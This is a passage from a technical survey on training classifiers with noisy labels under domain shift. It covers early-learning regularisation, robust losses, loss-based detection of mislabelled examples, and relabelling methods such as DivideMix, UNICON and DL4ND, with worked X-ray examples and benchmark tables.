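The gradient of the extra term is divided by $1-\bar{y}\cdot p$, so it grows as the model's prediction $p$ and its average over earlier steps, $\bar{y}$, agree more closely. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia but has the pseudo-label "healthy". The model gives pneumonia 80%, and the average is 90%. Cross-entropy pushes the prediction towards "healthy" with a strength of 0.8. Here $\bar{y}\cdot p$ is 0.74, and the extra term pushes towards pneumonia with a strength of $0.49\lambda$. With $\lambda = 3$ that is 1.48, enough to outweigh the wrong label.

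The logarithm in the ELR term matters because a penalty that only pulls the prediction towards the average stops pushing once the two are equal, while cross-entropy on the wrong label still pushes with a strength of 0.8. In the same situation, the ELR term pushes with $0.3\lambda$. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. When their penalty was the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, raising its weight made the predictions worse. Computing averaged targets without the extra term also failed, because the targets eventually fitted the wrong labels.

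Yi and colleagues prove that early learning also occurs when pseudo-labels near the decision boundary are always wrong. Their theorem covers a linear classifier with two bell-shaped classes and at most half the labels wrong. It guarantees that at some early point the classifier predicts the true class for a certain share of the mislabelled examples. The guaranteed share exceeds 50% only if the class centres are about 50 standard deviations apart, compared with 2 in the X-ray example, so the measured accuracies are better evidence than the theorem.

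The table shows those accuracies for DomainNet, limited to its 40 most common classes, and for VisDA. NRC and G-SFDA compare each target image with its nearest neighbours.

| Method | DomainNet, without → with ELR | VisDA, without → with ELR |
|---|---|---|
| Source model only | 61.0% → 73.8% | 46.6% → 74.6% |
| SHOT | 77.7% → 79.7% | 82.9% → 84.1% |
| G-SFDA | 72.8% → 74.6% | 84.8% → 86.4% |
| NRC | 76.4% → 79.4% | 85.4% → 85.8% |

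The source model's gains of 12.8 and 28 points are so large partly because they are measured from a model with no adaptation, so they include anything ordinary self-training would have gained. On DomainNet, ELR removed about a third of the source model's errors but only 9% of SHOT's.

SHOT already repairs many of the errors that ELR would prevent. It recomputes the pseudo-labels every epoch by assigning each image to the nearest class average, then trains on the improved labels. NRC and G-SFDA use neighbours to similar effect. Some memorisation remains, since NRC's accuracy on Office-Home fell during training and Yi and colleagues prevented the decline by adding ELR. But the errors that remain after cleaning are more often ones the model made from the beginning, which an average of early predictions can't correct.

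Results for individual classes support this explanation. On VisDA, ELR raised the source model's accuracy on knives from 6.3% to 97.1%, so early training must have recovered the right answer for most of them. On trucks, ELR lowered the source model's accuracy from 8.0% to 4.3% and SHOT's from 58.2% to 48.2%. If the model misclassifies most trucks as cars early in training, ELR preserves that mistake. The matrix that Diamant and colleagues learned on VisDA included the confusion between trucks and cars, and with it SHOT's accuracy on trucks rose to 65.7%.

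ELR's performance also depends on its settings. The best value of $\lambda$ with SHOT ranged from 1 to 25 across four datasets, and too large a value made the ELR term outweigh the adaptation method's own loss. Averaging predictions over many steps ($\beta = 0.99$) generally worked worse on DomainNet, because the predictions change so quickly. Choosing these values properly requires some labelled target data, which source-free adaptation is supposed to do without. Fast memorisation also explains why a method that relabels once per epoch did much worse than ELR, which acts on every batch.

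### Recent losses and labels from pretrained models

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a non-symmetric loss symmetric. It applies the method to generalised cross-entropy and reports promising results compared with earlier robust losses on symmetric, asymmetric and natural noise. Lemma 3.2 assumes symmetry, so it still applies to a fully symmetric version.

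Developers also use these losses to fine-tune pretrained models. *NLKI* (2025) trains small models to answer common-sense questions about pictures, using datasets where 10% to 30% of the answers are wrong. It starts with cross-entropy so that the model learns quickly, then switches to symmetric or generalised cross-entropy. One of its settings was 0.4 for the noisy datasets and 0.9 for a dataset with few errors, so using such a loss well requires a rough idea of the noise rate.

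When a pretrained model produces the labels, its errors tend to depend on features of the input. Ren studied this with 3D scans of rooms, using three networks that mislabelled about 20%, 35% and 40% of the data. Such errors are concentrated on thin objects, edges and surfaces without texture, whatever the class. A single transition matrix averages over these situations, so it corrects too little on a chair leg and too much on a seat. Ren's method applies a forward correction with a different blend of matrices for each input. In these tests it did better than existing methods, including generalised and symmetric cross-entropy. It also improved on labels from OpenSeg, a model that labels images from text descriptions.

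Ren's matrices come from the trained model's predictions, so the correction does nothing where that model has already learned the annotator's mistake. A pretrained labeller that makes few such errors therefore helps more than a better loss, as the Swin-B results on DomainNet also suggest.

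## Correcting or discarding suspect labels

A loss that tolerates wrong labels leaves them in the training data. The alternative is to try to find the mislabelled examples and either discard or relabel them. Distribution shift makes them harder to find, because a correctly labelled X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner can look much like a mislabelled one from a familiar scanner.

### How methods find suspect labels

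Most methods rely on one of three signs that a label is wrong: the model gives the recorded label a low probability, which means a high loss; two networks trained on the same data disagree about the example; or the example's features lie far from the average features of its recorded class. These signs are useful only after the network has learned the general pattern of each class and before it memorises individual errors.

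The simplest form of the small-loss rule keeps an example if its current loss is below a fixed cut-off. Han and colleagues list four problems with it:

- When some classes are rarer than others, typical losses differ between classes, so one cut-off treats them unequally.
- The loss on any one example goes up and down between epochs, so the selection is unstable.
- Choosing the cut-off by target accuracy takes target labels, which the developer doesn't have. Mislabelled examples also slip under a fixed cut-off later in training, as the network memorises them.
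- The rule discards blurred images along with mislabelled ones, although a blurred image with a correct label is still useful.

Co-teaching, an early and widely used method, trains two networks at once. In every batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. A network that trained on its own selection would become more confident in any wrong labels it had selected. The two networks make partly different mistakes, so each can reject some wrong labels that the other would keep.

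DivideMix also uses two networks, but it replaces the fixed cut-off with a statistical model of the losses. After a short period of ordinary training, it fits two bell curves to the losses of all the examples, one for low losses and one for high. The probability that an example with loss $\ell$ has a correct label is then taken to be

$$w = \frac{\pi_1 N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\pi_1 N(\ell;\mu_1,\sigma_1)+\pi_2 N(\ell;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}$$

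Here $N$ is the height of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\pi$ is the share of examples under it. Suppose 70% of the examples lie under a curve centred on a loss of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other 30% lie under a curve centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. An example with a loss of 0.5 has a 98% chance of belonging to the low-loss group, and one with a loss of 0.8 has a 36% chance. DivideMix still trains on the suspect examples, but replaces their labels with ones that the networks predict.

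A later method, UNICON, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the networks' prediction with the recorded label. When the label is a single class, the divergence depends only on the probability that the prediction gives to that class, so it ranks examples in the same order as cross-entropy would for the same prediction. The main change from DivideMix is that UNICON selects examples evenly across classes, because DivideMix relabelled some classes much more than others.

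Giving each image the label of the nearest class average can remove most of the label noise in one set of images and almost none in another. *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* reports a test that relabeled the source images this way once, when 40% of their labels were wrong. This lowered the noise rate from 40.0% to 3.6% on photographs of office objects taken with a digital SLR camera, but by only 0.1 percentage points on clip art, perhaps because drawings of the same object vary more than photographs of it.

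### Why detection misfires when domains differ

A two-curve model sorts examples into two groups, correctly labelled and mislabelled. Training data from several domains often contain a third group, correctly labelled examples from a domain that is hard for the network. Their losses fall between those of the other two groups. In the example above, a correct label with a loss of 0.8 would count as suspect.

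Wang and colleagues tested how well a network's features can tell mislabelled examples from shifted ones. They rotated handwritten digits by 0, 15, 30 or 45 degrees and treated each angle as a domain. They then flipped 30% of the labels within four pairs of similar digits, such as 1 and 7, and trained a network on this data. For each digit at each angle, they averaged the network's features and measured how far other examples lay from that average. The same digit at another angle should lie closer than a different digit at the same angle. But the two sets of distances overlapped substantially, so any cut-off would reject some correctly labelled digits or accept some mislabelled ones.

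Wang and colleagues tested whether doubtful examples can be discarded safely by training a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on a subset of the examples, called support vectors. More than 20% of the support vectors lay in the overlap, so discarding the doubtful examples would remove many that determine where the boundary goes.

The same problem occurred with real photographs. VLCS combines four photograph collections that share five classes: bird, car, chair, dog and person. When Wang and colleagues ran UNICON on it, most of the images it accepted as clean came from LabelMe, and it rejected most of SUN09. Their inspection of the labels implies that LabelMe's are the worst of the four, with about 60% wrong, against 43% of SUN09's, 14% of VOC2007's and one image in 1,415 from Caltech. Many of the mislabelled photographs show both a person and a car but carry only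 one label. Adding UNICON to the strongest domain generalisation baseline lowered out-of-domain accuracy from 87.7% to 82.8%.

### What removal does to a rare group

A filter can clean a dataset and still harm part of it. In the two-class X-ray example, a training set might contain 9,000 X-rays from a large hospital and 1,000 from a small one whose scanner lowers every score by 1. Half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and annotators flip 10% of the labels at random. Early in training, the model uses a threshold of 0, which is best for the large hospital. The developer removes every X-ray whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction.

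| Group | X-rays | Removed | Removed despite a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | 9,000 | 2,042 | 1,285 |
| Small hospital, healthy | 500 | 59 | 10 |
| Small hospital, pneumonia | 500 | 250 | 225 |

The filter lowers the noise rate from 10% to 2.2%, but it also removes half of the small hospital's pneumonia cases, and 90% of the removed cases had correct labels. They are the ones with scores below 0, which the model needs in order to learn that a low score can mean pneumonia at this hospital.

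A network can often identify which scanner produced an image, so it could learn a separate threshold for the small hospital. The best threshold there is −1, which gives an error of 15.9%, and random label errors don't change it. After filtering, however, every remaining label from the small hospital agrees with a threshold of 0. The network keeps that threshold, misses half the pneumonia cases and has an error of 26.1%. With enough data to average out the random errors, the network would have done better at the small hospital if the developer had left the labels alone. Relabelling would do the same harm, because each suspect X-ray would get the label that the old threshold implies.

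Filtering labels separately within each hospital and recorded class avoids most of the damage. Among the 500 X-rays that the small hospital recorded as pneumonia, the 450 correctly labelled ones have scores centred on 0 and the 50 wrongly labelled ones have scores centred on −2. Removing the 50 X-rays with the lowest scores discards about 31 wrong labels and 19 correct ones. Filtering this way requires a record of which hospital each X-ray came from and a rough estimate of the noise rate.

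Wang and colleagues tried a similar repair on VLCS by making UNICON relabel the same share of every domain. Out-of-domain accuracy rose from 82.8% to 86.8%, still below the 87.7% of the baseline without a filter. Balancing the domains also brings in more images from the noisy collections. In a test on the "person" class, the selection was clean but dominated by VOC2007 when few images were kept, and it became more balanced and noisier as more were added. Keeping only 20% gave the best accuracy.

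### Comparing each example with other domains

Wang and colleagues propose using the differences between domains to detect wrong labels. Most photographs of lions are sandy brown, so a photograph of a sandy brown dog mislabelled "lion" can resemble them. It looks much less like pencil sketches of lions, where colour doesn't help. A comparison across domains has to rely on features they share, such as shape.

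Their method, DL4ND, has four steps:

1. Train the network normally for a short time.
2. Fit a two-curve model to the losses, and accept the labels in the low-loss group as correct.
3. Average the features of the low-loss examples for each combination of class and domain.
4. Give each high-loss example the class of the nearest average from a different domain. This may confirm the label it already has.

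Using only low-loss examples for the averages largely removed the overlap in the rotated-digit experiment. After DL4ND, 98.1% of the labels were correct, against 75.7% for a version that averaged all the examples and compared each with its own domain. That version probably did not improve the labels, since flipping 30% of the labels for eight of the ten digits leaves about 76% correct. Accuracy on an unseen angle rose from 87.9% to 97.8%.

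The digit experiment changed two parts of the method at once. Wang and colleagues tested them separately on VLCS and on CHAMMI-CP, a set of microscope images of cells with very noisy labels. The table shows in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, in per cent, for each method when used with the same baseline.

| Treatment of suspect labels | VLCS, in / out | Cell images, in / out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 / 87.7 | 78.3 / 41.5 |
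| UNICON | 87.8 / 82.8 | 75.4 / 43.3 |
| UNICON, same share of each domain | 89.3 / 86.8 | 77.0 / 46.3 |
| DL4ND | 91.9 / 88.6 | 76.6 / 47.3 |
| DL4ND, removing instead of relabelling | 88.5 / 87.2 | 70.9 / 47.2 |
| DL4ND, comparing within the same domain | 88.6 / 87.8 | 68.5 / 49.0 |
| DL4ND, averaging all examples | 88.2 / 87.0 | 73.6 / 45.8 |

Relabelling did better than removal on both datasets, mainly in-domain. On VLCS, DL4ND gained only 0.9 points out-of-domain over leaving the labels unchanged, so its main advantage there is that it did not lower accuracy as UNICON did. On the cell images, comparing within the same domain gave the best out-of-domain accuracy but greatly reduced in-domain accuracy. The domains in that dataset are repetitions of one experiment in the same laboratory, so they differ less than the photograph collections do.

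DL4ND's gains were largest where Wang and colleagues added a lot of artificial noise. With 60% symmetric noise on Office-Home, it raised out-of-domain accuracy by 9 to 12 points, depending on the baseline. With 40% of labels flipped between similar classes on DomainNet, it added 7 to 9 points. But on the wildlife pictures of TerraIncognita with 20% noise, it lowered the accuracy of ERM++ from 45.0% to 43.2% out-of-domain and from 75.9% to 73.0% in-domain.

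How much DL4ND helps also depends on the length of the initial training. On the same wildlife pictures, it added about 3 points to SAGM's out-of-domain accuracy when it began after 1,200 steps, but a point or less when it began after 1,000 or 1,500. Wang and colleagues recommend using validation data to choose the length, though that choice could be poor if the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

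DL4ND needs at least two source domains that share the same classes, and a record of which domain each example came from. A hospital with one source model and no source data can't use it. DL4ND also assumes that a class means the same thing in every domain. The former miners described earlier have old lung scars that look exactly like pneumonia. DL4ND could compare their X-rays with pneumonia cases from another hospital and change a correct "healthy" label to "pneumonia". It would also miss errors that annotators make in every domain, because the network learns them and their loss stays low.

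### Cleaning source labels before adaptation

Adapting from a single source domain avoids part of this difficulty. A filter that runs before adaptation compares source examples only with one another, so the shift to the target domain can't affect it. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason filters built for adaptation may not work on training data from several domains.

The curriculum that Han and colleagues designed in 2020 is a filter of this kind. A network first trains on the noisy source data for 30 epochs, and the program records the loss on every example in each epoch. It averages the 30 losses, which smooths out the fluctuations, and ranks the examples within each recorded class, so that classes with higher losses don't lose more examples. If the noise rate in a class is $r$, it keeps the share

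$$p = \max\{\,1-1.2\,r,\;\; 0.8\,(1-r)\,\}$$

with the lowest average loss. Only these trusted examples go on to the adaptation stage. At a noise rate of 40% the rule keeps 52% of each class, although 60% of the labels are correct. Even a perfect ranking would therefore discard 13% of the correct labels, which Han and colleagues accept as the price of a safer selection.

They tested the curriculum under both label noise and distribution shift, using the office photographs described earlier with 40% of the source labels replaced at random. MentorNet, which handles noisy labels but ignores the shift, averaged 67.2% accuracy on the target domains, and the alignment method MDD, which ignores the noise, averaged 71.9%. An earlier method that combines adaptation with a fixed cut-off reached 76.6%, and the curriculum combined with their own alignment method reached 83.6%. In a separate comparison,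 filtering again in every epoch gave 73.3% and filtering once in advance gave 75.9%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the averaging and the ranking by class.

The curriculum keeps blurred images if their labels seem right. When Han and colleagues corrupted 40% of the source images instead of the labels, accuracy was 87.2% with the corrupted images kept and 85.4% with them deleted. The curriculum's advantage over MDD was smaller on a real noisy dataset with source images from Bing (81.7% against 78.9%). The curriculum needs the noise rate of each class. Han and colleagues set this from the rate they had added, and suggest estimating it with a transition matrix when it is unknown.

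### Giving suspect examples new labels

Removing suspect examples leaves little data when most labels are wrong. At 80% noise, Han and colleagues' rule keeps 16% of each class, or about three images from a class of 20. It also tends to discard examples near the boundary between classes, because they have high losses whether or not their labels are right. Li and colleagues raise both objections, and their method, robust self-training with label refinement, relabels suspect source examples instead.

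The method trains two labelling networks and a target network on top of shared features. Each labelling network fits a two-component mixture model to the source losses and accepts an example as clean if its probability of belonging to the low-loss group exceeds 60%. For the remaining source examples and all target examples, both networks predict labels for a slightly altered and a heavily altered version of each image, and the method keeps the new label only if the predictions agree. To counter a change in class frequencies between the domains, it then selects the same number of new labels for each class, starting with a small share and raising it as training continues. The target network trains only on target examples with labels selected this way.

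Requiring agreement worked better than requiring confidence. In tests with 40% source noise, target labels chosen by confidence became less accurate during training on several tasks, while those chosen by agreement stayed highly accurate. This fits the earlier finding that a source model can be very confident about target examples it gets wrong.

Li and colleagues also tested with both causes present, using artificial noise on the same office photographs. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent.

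| Source labels changed | Removal (curriculum) | Relabelling (label refinement) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 79.2 |
| 60% | 60.3 | 71.6 |
| 70% | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| 80% | 24.0 | 50.0 |

Relabelling has a small advantage over removal at 40% noise and a large one at higher rates. At 40%, removal was still more accurate on one transfer, by 92.0% to 86.9%. The last row exaggerates the advantage of relabelling, because the curriculum scored 0.1% on two of the six transfers, well below the 3% expected from guessing among 31 classes. Training probably failed in those two runs. On the other four, the curriculum averages about 36% and relabelling about 56%. The methods also differ in more than how they treat suspect labels, since only Li and colleagues' method balances the classes and trains on target pseudo-labels. They report that accuracy fell when they left out either the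 balancing or the relabelling, so relabelling explains only part of the gap.

*Nested Graph Pseudo-Label Refinement for Noisy Label Domain Adaptation Learning* applies a related idea to graphs. It trains two kinds of network on the noisy source labels, one that passes information along the links and one that analyses paths and other substructures directly. During this stage, an extra loss term pushes the prediction for each graph towards those for similar graphs, which weakens the influence of isolated wrong labels. One network then labels the target graphs, the other trains on the labels with at least 90% confidence, and the two swap roles. This resembles co-teaching, except that the networks exchange target pseudo-labels instead of source examples.

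The tests combined label noise with distribution shift, and 30% of the source labels were wrong. In one test, the researchers split a set of protein graphs into four parts by density and transferred models between the parts. Averaged over the 12 transfers, an ordinary graph network scored 48.5% and co-teaching 49.7%. Cleaning the source labels alone gained almost nothing because it did not address the shift. The best adaptation method with no protection against noise averaged 58.0%, an earlier method that handles both problems 65.8%, and the new method 68.6%. Removing either of the new method's two networks lowered its average to about 51%. The exchange between the two networks therefore seems essential, although such a large drop could also mean that one network alone trained badly in this setup.

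Removing suspect examples from the target data can also help or hurt. The confusing-pair method assigns each target image to the nearest class average, then recomputes the averages without the 20% of images farthest from them. With 40% source noise on the office photographs, leaving out those images raised average accuracy from 83.3% to 83.6%. But it lowered accuracy on the two easiest transfers, where the classes were already well separated and most of the distant images had been assigned correctly.

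Correcting one specific confusion helped more, raising the average to 86.3%. The method finds the pair of classes that most often appear together as an image's two most likely labels, then moves the doubtful images from one class to the other. In one run, the pair was hole punchers and staplers. The first correction moved too many images, and the model then recognised every stapler but only 48% of the hole punchers. The method recovered only because it returned to the same pair later, and after two more corrections the model recognised close to 90% of each.

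### Treating source labels as noisy target labels

A source label can be right for the source domain and still mislead a model about the target domain. For example, if two hospitals use different size cut-offs for lung nodules, one hospital could treat some of the other's labels as errors. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation with Source Label Adaptation*, from 2023, treats every source label as possibly wrong for the target domain. It assumes the developer also has one or three labelled target examples per class.

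The method corrects source labels using the target domain. It gives the unlabelled target images pseudo-labels, averages the features of each class, and predicts a class for each source image from its distance to these averages. The new label is 70% the original label and 30% this prediction. The method doesn't use the model's own predictions for this because the model fits the source labels so closely that its predictions repeat them. After about 2,000 training steps, the difference between the predictions and the labels was close to zero, and mixing them changed almost nothing.

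Across two datasets and two existing adaptation methods, the correction added between 0.9 and 2.5 points on average. An ideal correction could add far more. On one transfer, from artistic images to clip art, a simple model scored 52.9% when trained with the original source labels and 82.9% when trained with ideal labels. The ideal labels come from a model that already performs well on the target domain, so they contain information that a developer wouldn't have. The gap shows how much source labels can matter, but not how much a practical method could gain.

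The 2023 experiments added no wrong labels to the source data, so they tested the method under shift alone. Real annotation errors could make the method work worse, because the target pseudo-labels come from a model trained on those errors, or better, because the target averages provide a check on the source labels. The experiments provide no evidence for either possibility.

### Why one correction per epoch comes too late

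Progressive label correction uses the early-learning period by replacing doubtful labels with the model's predictions once per epoch. That is usually soon enough for the annotators' errors it was designed for, but Yi and colleagues found that networks began to fit wrong pseudo-labels within a few batches.

Suppose a hospital adapts a model to 6,400 X-rays in batches of 64, or 100 batches per epoch. If the network starts to memorise wrong pseudo-labels after 20 batches, it trains on them for another 80 before the first correction at the end of the epoch. By then, its predictions for many mislabelled X-rays match the wrong labels, so replacing those labels with the predictions changes nothing. The source-label correction failed for the same reason when it used the model's own predictions.

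Yi and colleagues found that progressive label correction did better than plain cross-entropy on all four of their datasets but much worse than early-learning regularisation. It came closest to early-learning regularisation on DomainNet, where the networks memorised more slowly.

How labels are corrected matters as well as how often. SHOT takes its pseudo-labels from class averages and adapts well, even though it also updates them only once per epoch. A network can memorise the wrong label of a single X-ray without moving the class average much, so comparing the X-ray with class averages can still recover the right label after the network's own prediction has changed. If most of a class has the wrong label, as with 79% of the pneumonia cases in the earlier example, the average moves too, and correcting more often won't help by itself.
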